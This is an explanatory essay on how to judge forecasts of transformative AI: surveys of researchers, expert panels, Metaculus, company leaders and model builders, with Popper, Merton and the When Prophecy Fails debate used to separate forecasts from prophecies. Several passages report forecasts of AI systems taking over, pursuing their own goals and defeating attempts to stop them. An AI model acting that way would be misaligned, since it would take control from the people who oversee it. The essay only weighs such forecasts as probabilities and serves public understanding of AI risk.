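# How far to trust expert and insider forecasts of transformative AI, and how to weigh them against science fiction

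## What is being predicted, and by whom

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. AI researchers, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and writers all publish predicted dates for its arrival, or for that of a system that would bring it about. As of late 2026, these dates range from next year to the end of the century.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, has one of the earliest forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that an AI good enough for a company to dismiss all its human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Two weeks later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defended his expectation of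 superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) by 2030. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows current progress.

Many qualified people expect a longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for human-level AI is 2050. AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts put the automation of every occupation at 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A reader with no training in the field cannot check how most of these figures were reached.

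Most of the dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or for something close to it. Few are for transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on society and may come years after AGI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates the delay in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

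Definitions of AGI vary widely, and some forecasters don't give one. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report* for 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that without a definition, nobody will know how to grade that prediction a year from now.

### One date out of many

In this field, a timeline is the set of probabilities that a person or group gives for when AI will reach a stated milestone. The single year in a headline is one point from that set, and a different point would give an earlier or later year.

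Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, spreads 100 percentage points over the years ahead according to when she thinks some milestone will first arrive:

| Period | Chance of arrival in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030–2033 | 15% | 50% |
| 2034–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| 2046–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% |

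Her median date is the end of 2033, which means she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived by then. Her modal date, the single most likely year, is 2028, though she gives it only a 15% chance. Her 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of her probability, runs from 2028 to 2060. A journalist could accurately report her forecast as either 2028 or 2033.

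Real timelines for AI tend to have this lopsided shape, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. Alexander's figures for AGI (his 90% of knowledge-work jobs) are 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The gap between mode and median has already caused public confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months later, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

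Two people's dates can also differ much more than their probabilities. In November 2026 Patel hosted a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But Kokotajlo puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. An intelligence explosion here means a burst of self-accelerating progress that ends in AI more competent than any human expert. Both told Patel that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either is high enough to call for a plan.

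### Who makes the forecasts

The largest samples come from surveys of AI researchers. For its newest survey, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues the year before, and received 1,580 usable answers. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey in 2016.

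These respondents can draw on knowledge of the technology, but their answers are not very consistent. Their date for automating every occupation is 2098, 56 years after their date for automating every task, even though an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even wider gap in the previous round, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs that machines could do better, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about the question. It adds that skill with one type of algorithm does not make someone good at judging trends across the field. The sample also probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at those venues.

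Some of the precision in a survey's headline year comes from the analyst. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that in the rounds up to 2023, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get the headline year, the analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and then merges the curves, and both steps take judgement.

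Smaller polls can give very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that when the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. An online poll of about a hundred people is weak evidence of what the field thinks, but it is better evidence that people mean different things by AGI.

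Superforecasters are generalists who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions a year or so ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute includes them in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, alongside AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists. For the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute set a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

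The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median date of 2047. When people quote these dates, it is easy to leave out the condition that it happens by 2100. An expert with exactly these views would reach a 50% chance overall only in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

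The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would reach one of the top two levels, for which the institute's examples are agriculture and the rise of humans. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts expect enormous effects from systems that don't meet the AGI definition.

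Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one, gives much earlier dates. In March 2026, the combined forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, from about 1,800 forecasters, was September 2032. The forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which sets an easier milestone, was April 2028. Metaculus forecasters have done well on near-term political and economic events, but it is uncertain whether that skill carries over to a novel event years away. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the AGI question attracts people who are unusually keen on AI.

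Company insiders, people who work or recently worked at the firms building the most advanced AI, see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have work to promote and money to raise. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, they pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years. Such predictions rarely come with a clear definition of AGI.

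Model builders try to calculate the date by extending measurable trends to the level they think a milestone requires and adding assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relies most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues ran several calculations from this and related data, and the results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the calculations draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports about its staff and its automation, so errors in those inputs would throw the results off together. Even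 the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026.

Some predictions come from storytellers. *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolations, war games, comments from experts and experience at OpenAI, and states that its goal was predictive accuracy. Novelists usually don't have that aim or attach probabilities, although a few have made predictions in their own names. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge announced that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* notes that we are now slightly past that date.

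The same people appear under several of these headings. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, builds models and writes scenarios. Eli Lifland helped lead Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, before working on *AI 2027* and the models. When a superforecaster, a model and a scenario all point to the same year, their agreement may reflect the judgment of the same few people.

### Current forecasts side by side

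| Kind of source | Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | AI Impacts, via Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | September 2026 (answers from December 2024) |
| Expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | June 2026 |
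| Open forecasting site | Metaculus | General AI, including robotic skills | September 2032 | March 2026 |
| Company leaders | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, via Kokotajlo and colleagues | AGI, without a shared definition | No median; within about five years | By April 2025 |
| Model builders | Lifland and colleagues | AI that makes human AI researchers redundant | 2027 | November 2026 |
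| Scenario writer | Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | June 2026 |

The medians span 23 years, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different milestones. An AI could replace the researchers at an AI company well before it could outdo lawyers, accountants and everyone else at a tolerable price. The forecasts were also made at different times. The surveyed researchers answered before any of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and only the model builders took METR's estimate into account.

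### Hype, or too slow?

People who distrust these dates make two opposing complaints. One is that the dates are always hype. ICTA-UAB, an environmental science institute in Barcelona, notes in *How do researchers feel about the potential impacts of AI on research?* (2026) that some people see AI builders' recent warnings as a hype strategy. Some embarrassing misses lend this complaint support. The small website AI Forecast Ledger grades the loudest public predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had marked four of the five settled ones as missed, including a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their loudness are a poor sample, but the pattern will be familiar to anyone who follows the news.

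Todd (2026) makes the other complaint in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, arguing that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected less progress than occurred in the past 18 months. In his most striking example, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

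Both complaints could be correct about the predictions they single out. The scorecard grades bold claims by famous people, while Todd mostly grades numerical estimates of things like test scores and revenue. Todd also thinks company leaders were more early than wrong. By his reckoning, a reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done pretty well.

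## Telling a forecast from a prophecy and a narrative

Todd and the AI Forecast Ledger could grade only predictions that had a date and something to check. Many well-known statements about AI have neither, so waiting will not settle them. It makes sense to identify the kind of statement before asking whether it is likely to be right.

A forecast is a claim that a defined event will happen by a date, with a stated probability, in a form that someone can later score. It should be clear in advance which outcome, by which date, would count against the forecaster. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align AI with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. This has all the parts of a forecast, but it is hard to score. The newspaper's summary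 says "this decade" where the article says "the next decade", a difference of about six years. Nobody would be alive to score the forecast if extinction happened, and if it didn't, someone who gave it a little over 10% would be penalized very little.

A prophecy announces unconditionally what must come, and its author accepts no outcome as a refutation. A reader can identify one by asking what would make the author withdraw it. A confident tone does not make a statement a prophecy. "High tide is at noon tomorrow" is confident and unconditional, but anyone on the beach at noon could see if it was wrong.

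A narrative is a connected story about how events unfold. It persuades because each step seems to follow from the one before, and its author need not believe that any of it will happen. A reader can test a narrative by listing the claims its author would bet on, and for most novels that list is empty. *AI 2027* is a story with forecasts attached. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", a criticism that leaves open how accurate its forecasts will be.

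Coherence is a poor guide to probability. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The whole story has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). A sixth such step may make the plot more satisfying, but it cuts the chance to 26%.

The same person can make different kinds of statement within days. When METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". His group's forecast, which the blogger Zvi quotes alongside that remark, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Someone who read only the remark would think Kokotajlo was nearly certain. The tests therefore apply to individual statements, and a person's reputation as a forecaster or a doomsayer can't replace them.

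### Popper's case against historical prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper drew the best-known line between prediction and prophecy in a 1948 address, which became a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). His target was historicism, the view that history has a plot and that whoever works it out can know the future. His main example was Marxism. Historicists reasoned that if astronomers can predict eclipses, a good enough science of society should be able to predict revolutions. Popper's reply has four premises:

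1. Ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. If you heat the kettle enough, the water will boil. If goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders, a black market will develop.
2. A scientist can get an unconditional prediction from a conditional one by adding the fact that the condition holds. A doctor who knows that scarlet fever causes a rash, and who has diagnosed scarlet fever, can predict the rash.
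3. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system qualifies because empty space protects it from interference and its movements repeat.
4. Modern society is not such a system. Its most striking developments don't repeat, and new scientific discoveries keep creating situations without precedent.

So nobody can derive long-range prophecies about society from science. Popper allowed for limited foresight where history repeats itself, as in the rise of new tyrannies.

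Popper used "prophecy" more broadly than the definition above, and counted an eclipse prediction as a perfectly scientific prophecy. He made the complaint about irrefutability separately, against the Marxist theory of dialectic, which holds that history moves through contradictions. Marx had predicted that the change to socialism would be less drawn-out and violent than the industrial revolution. Popper argued that when predictions like this failed, the theory was elastic enough to explain the failure as well as it would have explained success.

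Many AI timelines avoid the simplest version of Popper's charge because they are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and other forecasters assume that investment continues. But these conditional forecasts still have less support than a prediction that a heated kettle will boil. People have boiled water countless times with the same result, while AI has only one history so far. Popper similarly argued that the evolution of plants and animals is a historical fact, but that no law determines where it will lead. A rising line on a chart of AI capabilities is a historical fact in the same sense. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also can't rely on stationarity, because they predict that the near future will be unlike the past.

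Popper later gave an argument that bears on AI even more directly. *Historical Laws*, a review of his work, summarizes it: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history by those methods either. The date of transformative AI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so the argument seems to apply to it. If the argument works, it counts against late dates as much as early ones, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 is also predicting the growth of knowledge.

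The argument's second premise is the most open to challenge. Predicting the content of a discovery more or less requires making it, but predicting that someone will reach a given level of performance is easier, because it doesn't require knowing how. Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems had completed under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now completed about 40%. Someone who doesn't know which techniques will raise that figure next year can still give sensible odds on how far it will rise. Those odds might be badly off, but comparing them with the outcome would show that.

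Popper conceded part of this himself in a 1957 preface, quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*. He wrote that his argument leaves room for testing social theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions, and that it rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. New knowledge strongly affects when transformative AI will arrive, so nobody should present a timeline as if it were as reliable as an eclipse prediction. A forecaster who gives a probability and is willing to have it scored claims less. Popper's argument doesn't show that such probabilities are worthless, and their value depends on how accurate they have proved.

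### What happens when the date passes

People who compare AI forecasters to a doomsday cult usually have *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) in mind. In this study, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

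Martin sent her followers out to the backyard more than once to meet the saucers, but none came. Early on the 21st she announced a new message that the flood was off because the group had spread so much light. The followers then contacted the press and arranged to sing carols on Christmas Eve, when they thought the aliens might arrive. According to the psychologists, the group had previously shunned recruits but now went looking for them, and its members believed more firmly than before. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with the facts. People who have given up a lot for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, can ease the discomfort by persuading others.

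*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. Members had been trying to win converts well before December. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's two most important followers, had sent out press releases in August and September and lost his job at a university health centre for preaching to patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered heavily. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

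Other researchers had already struggled to find the same pattern. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group in which a failed prophecy did not lead to more recruiting, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses in which recruiting suffered. Scholars still disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Dawson (1999) reviewed the cases and concluded that many do, and argued that researchers should look beyond Festinger's theory to the various ways groups cope. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly replied that surviving groups are easier to study than vanished ones, which makes survival look more common than it is. Kelly examined five cases that an earlier scholar had cited as examples of survival and found that two groups had broken up at once, one had lost many members and one could not be traced.

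AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'* quotes a critic of Kelly, Saha, who thinks Kelly was too dismissive of members' continued belief in UFOs and points out that standards for this kind of fieldwork were different 70 years ago. Neither point supports the claim that the group recruited harder because its prophecy failed. *When Prophecy Fails* is therefore weak evidence about how believers behave, and even weaker evidence about how AI researchers will behave if their forecast dates pass without transformative AI.

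Probability gives a better reason than psychology to be suspicious of a date that keeps moving. Suppose someone says with 90% confidence that AGI will arrive within three years, is wrong, and then makes the same forecast twice more and is wrong both times. If 90% had been the right figure each time, the chance of three misses in a row would have been 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). It is far more likely that the confidence was misplaced or the method behind it was bad. Three misses are much weaker evidence against someone who gave 20% each time, because that person had about an even chance of missing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

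The warning sign is a date that moves while the confidence and the method stay the same. Moving the date is fine if something else changes with it. The AI Futures Project, for example, has moved its dates in both directions and named its evidence each time. It pushed them back at the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and pulled them forward in November 2026 because of METR's estimate.

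### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions about people can change what they do, whereas announcing the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this difference in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his fictional example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank, the Last National, is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the next day the bank is ruined. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect".

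Merton's example of war is closer to AI. Two countries believe war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps bring about the war. Predictions of imminent AGI could work similarly, by attracting money and talent to the field and by convincing each company or government that a rival will get there first if it slows down. The size of this effect is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the past few years without the predictions.

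Someone who only wants to know what will happen has no reason to discount a prediction for being self-fulfilling, but its success is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the technology. In Merton's example, a rumour causes the failure of a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. He warned that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

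In a footnote, Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. Many warnings about AI are meant to work this way. Christiano devoted the last of his three November lectures to ways to reduce the risk. If governments acted on his advice and no disaster followed, an observer in 2030 could not tell whether the advice had prevented one or there had never been any danger.

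A forecaster has to state the conditions of a forecast beforehand, or they could be invented later to excuse a failure. Someone who said only "AGI in 2027" can't blame regulation in 2028. Lifland and colleagues did state a condition when they wrote that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If the leading companies agree to a long pause next spring, that forecast is void and shouldn't be counted as a miss. It is a miss if there is no pause and no such AI by the end of 2027.

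Stating a condition still leaves some room for argument. "Substantial" could cover anything from a six-month moratorium to a few delayed releases, and the group would have a stronger defence if it had said which it meant. Also, if the condition isn't met, nobody learns whether the forecaster was right. A forecaster can partly make up for this by also predicting something that should happen before anyone intervenes, such as next year's score on those freelance jobs.

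Some forecasts can't be excused by saying that people heeded the warning. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, all things considered. These figures already include the chance that people will listen and act, so he can't ask for the forecast to be set aside if they do and nothing terrible happens. In the same post, he also says he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. That conditional forecast would not apply if alignment improved first.

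### Four statements, rewritten

Christiano opened his first lecture, on 9 November 2026, by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The transcript, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), describes the event fairly clearly. AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, Donald Trump included, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano gave a clear deadline but deliberately left out a probability. He said that there was no quantitative model to draw on and no set of similar past events, so any number would be somebody's subjective opinion.

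He said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real risk is much lower because development won't go that fast, but he thinks it is still exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. His statement is a forecast rather than a prophecy because it makes the risk depend on what people do, but it gives no number for the risk he actually expects.

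"High risk" is also easy to misread as "likely". A 15% chance is low for rain but very high for a plane crash, and Christiano could have used the words "high risk" for his September figure. His number may have risen since. Infobae reports that within two months he went from a 50% chance of sustained acceleration to about two-thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence. In the podcast that thezvi summarised, he called the danger over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", but that could also describe 4%, since 4% is four times 1% and only two and a half times smaller than 10%. In the first lecture he saw material risk within six to 12 months, but in the second, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he saw it within six to 18.

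Dwarkesh Patel predicts that by 2030 there will be AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. This is a forecast, because a single field in which people still do better would prove it wrong, but it sounds more like prophecy than Christiano's sentence does because it has no condition and no hint of doubt. It also gives no probability, and "by 2030" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

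Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that the companies' AIs would "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". The Los Angeles Times quotes him as adding that they would transform any field overnight and gain real power. The warning has no date, probability or condition, so even if no such system exists in 2035, it could still be said to be coming "soon". As worded, this is a prophecy, although Coxon might well agree to specific terms if asked. He also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A survey could check that claim, because it is about what people think now.

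Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that in February Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The forecast's weakness is that two honest judges could disagree about whether the geniuses had arrived. Amodei also expects them within a few years, possibly even in 2026, but his 90% doesn't apply to that much bolder claim.

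Here is one way to make each statement scorable. An X marks a probability that only the speaker can supply.

| Speaker | A version that someone could score | What the rewriting had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 15% chance that by 9 November 2029, AI systems acting on their own goals will have displaced the US government or defeated its attempt to stop them | A probability, borrowed from September, when he was writing about "loss of control"; a visible sign of takeover |
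| Patel | X% chance that on 31 December 2030, blind judges will rate AI's work at least as highly as that of leading experts in all of 40 fields listed in advance | A probability; an exact day; a list of fields; a way to compare |
| Coxon | X% chance that by 31 December 2028, one AI system will have broken into all of 20 well-defended networks whose owners agreed to the test | A probability; a date; a sample to stand in for "anything" |
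| Amodei | 90% chance that by the end of February 2036, AI running in one data centre will solve at least as many of 100 new research problems as a team of 1,000 leading scientists given the same time | A test for "geniuses"; a size for the "country" |

Each rewritten claim is narrower than the original, and its author could fairly object. Coxon may care much more about AI gaining power than about 20 networks. If so, he could propose a different test, and readers would learn more about what he expects.

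## Checking which event, date and probability are meant

Two forecasts with different dates contradict each other only if they are about the same event. A VentureBeat story gave AI a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs* (Catacora, 2024) gave the year as 2116. Both reported on the same AI Impacts survey, whose organisers asked about nearly the same thing in two different ways.

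### What would count as each milestone

AI Impacts uses the top two milestones in this table, and the AI Futures Project uses the other three.

| Milestone | Definition | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines win on both quality and cost at any task a sceptic proposes, including physical ones |
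| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | The same result for whole jobs, from surgeon to shop assistant |
| Automated Coder | AI can do all of an AI company's programming | The company's software work continues at full speed without human programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI | An all-AI team makes more progress than an all-human team with the same computing power |
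| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI beats leading specialists in nearly every kind of white-collar work |

Both AI Impacts definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Machines could therefore reach either milestone while every surgeon and truck driver still had a job, which makes the milestones hard to observe. No finite list of tests could prove that high-level machine intelligence had arrived, because a single task that people still do better would show that it hadn't.

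The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher compares AIs working without people to people working without AIs. A company that had passed this milestone might well keep its human researchers, because people and AIs together could still do better than AIs alone. So Lifland and colleagues could be right even if no company has dismissed its researchers by the end of 2027. The direct test would be a contest between AIs alone and people alone, but a company is unlikely to take AI away from its best researchers for months to check a forecast.

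News that AI writes a company's code is better evidence about the Automated Coder than about the Superhuman AI Researcher. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. A researcher also needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, roughly the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worth running.

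Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest of the three to high-level machine intelligence, but it doesn't have to do manual work. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected it to take another 17 years before AI could wire a new house. Someone who thinks robots will lag far behind software could, without contradiction, expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2028 and high-level machine intelligence in 2042.

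A shared definition helps only if it is precise. According to Playtech, the organisers of the small Cybernews poll told everyone that AGI meant a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. This does not specify how many tasks count as "a wide range". Some respondents thought such a system already existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

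The Forecasting Research Institute left much less room for interpretation when it asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR's benchmark. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups were answering the same checkable question, so the differences reflect real disagreement.

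### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has put almost the same questions to AI researchers four times.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 (published in 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

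The respondent numbers for the first three rounds come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio gives the results of the fourth. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers widened the sample in 2023 from two publication venues to six. They found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and offered each $50, and 15% answered at least one question. In 2024 the response rate was 10%.

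A low response rate distorts the date only if the people who reply expect different dates from the people who don't. The organisers could check this only indirectly, by comparing response rates across groups. Most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a sample with fewer of them would probably have produced a later date.

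The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. One of those 13 years comes from the analysts, who first published the 2022 result as 2059 and revised it to 2060 after cleaning the data and changing some code.

### Why similar questions got answers 69 years apart

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,714 people forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans ("high-level machine intelligence"), and 774 forecast when every occupation could be fully automated ("full automation of labour"). The combined forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

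*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the gap without choosing between them. One is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about occupations might have allowed for events such as a world war. But this can't explain much of the gap. The pooled answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, and full automation of labour only a 20% chance by 2051. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have had to put the chance of it preventing full automation by 2051 at 60% or more.

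The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. It is easier to see what might go wrong when a machine replaces a surgeon than when it does "every task". Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own. Some may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

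Probably few respondents had a settled view, and each group worked out a date from whatever the question brought to mind. If they meant both answers, they expected AI that can do everything better than people to go largely unused for generations, as thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*.

An even smaller change of wording also moved the date. The organisers asked half the respondents for the years by which a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate answers, so the analysts gave both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2040 and about 2057.

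These effects are too large for the surveys to support any particular year. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed, because their wording has stayed nearly the same. Both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022, and the gap between them has shrunk from 104 years to 56.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

For each year, AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by then. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Averaging the dates themselves would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean answer to when full automation of labour would become 50% likely was about 784,000 years away.

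An analyst could instead take the median probability for each year, which can change the headline date a lot. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone by 2045 at 96%, 33% and 21%. The mean is 50%, so the headline date is 2045. The median is 33%. If the second person's probability doesn't reach 50% until 2060, and the third person's is still lower then, the same answers give a headline date of 2060, because the very confident person no longer pulls the date forward.

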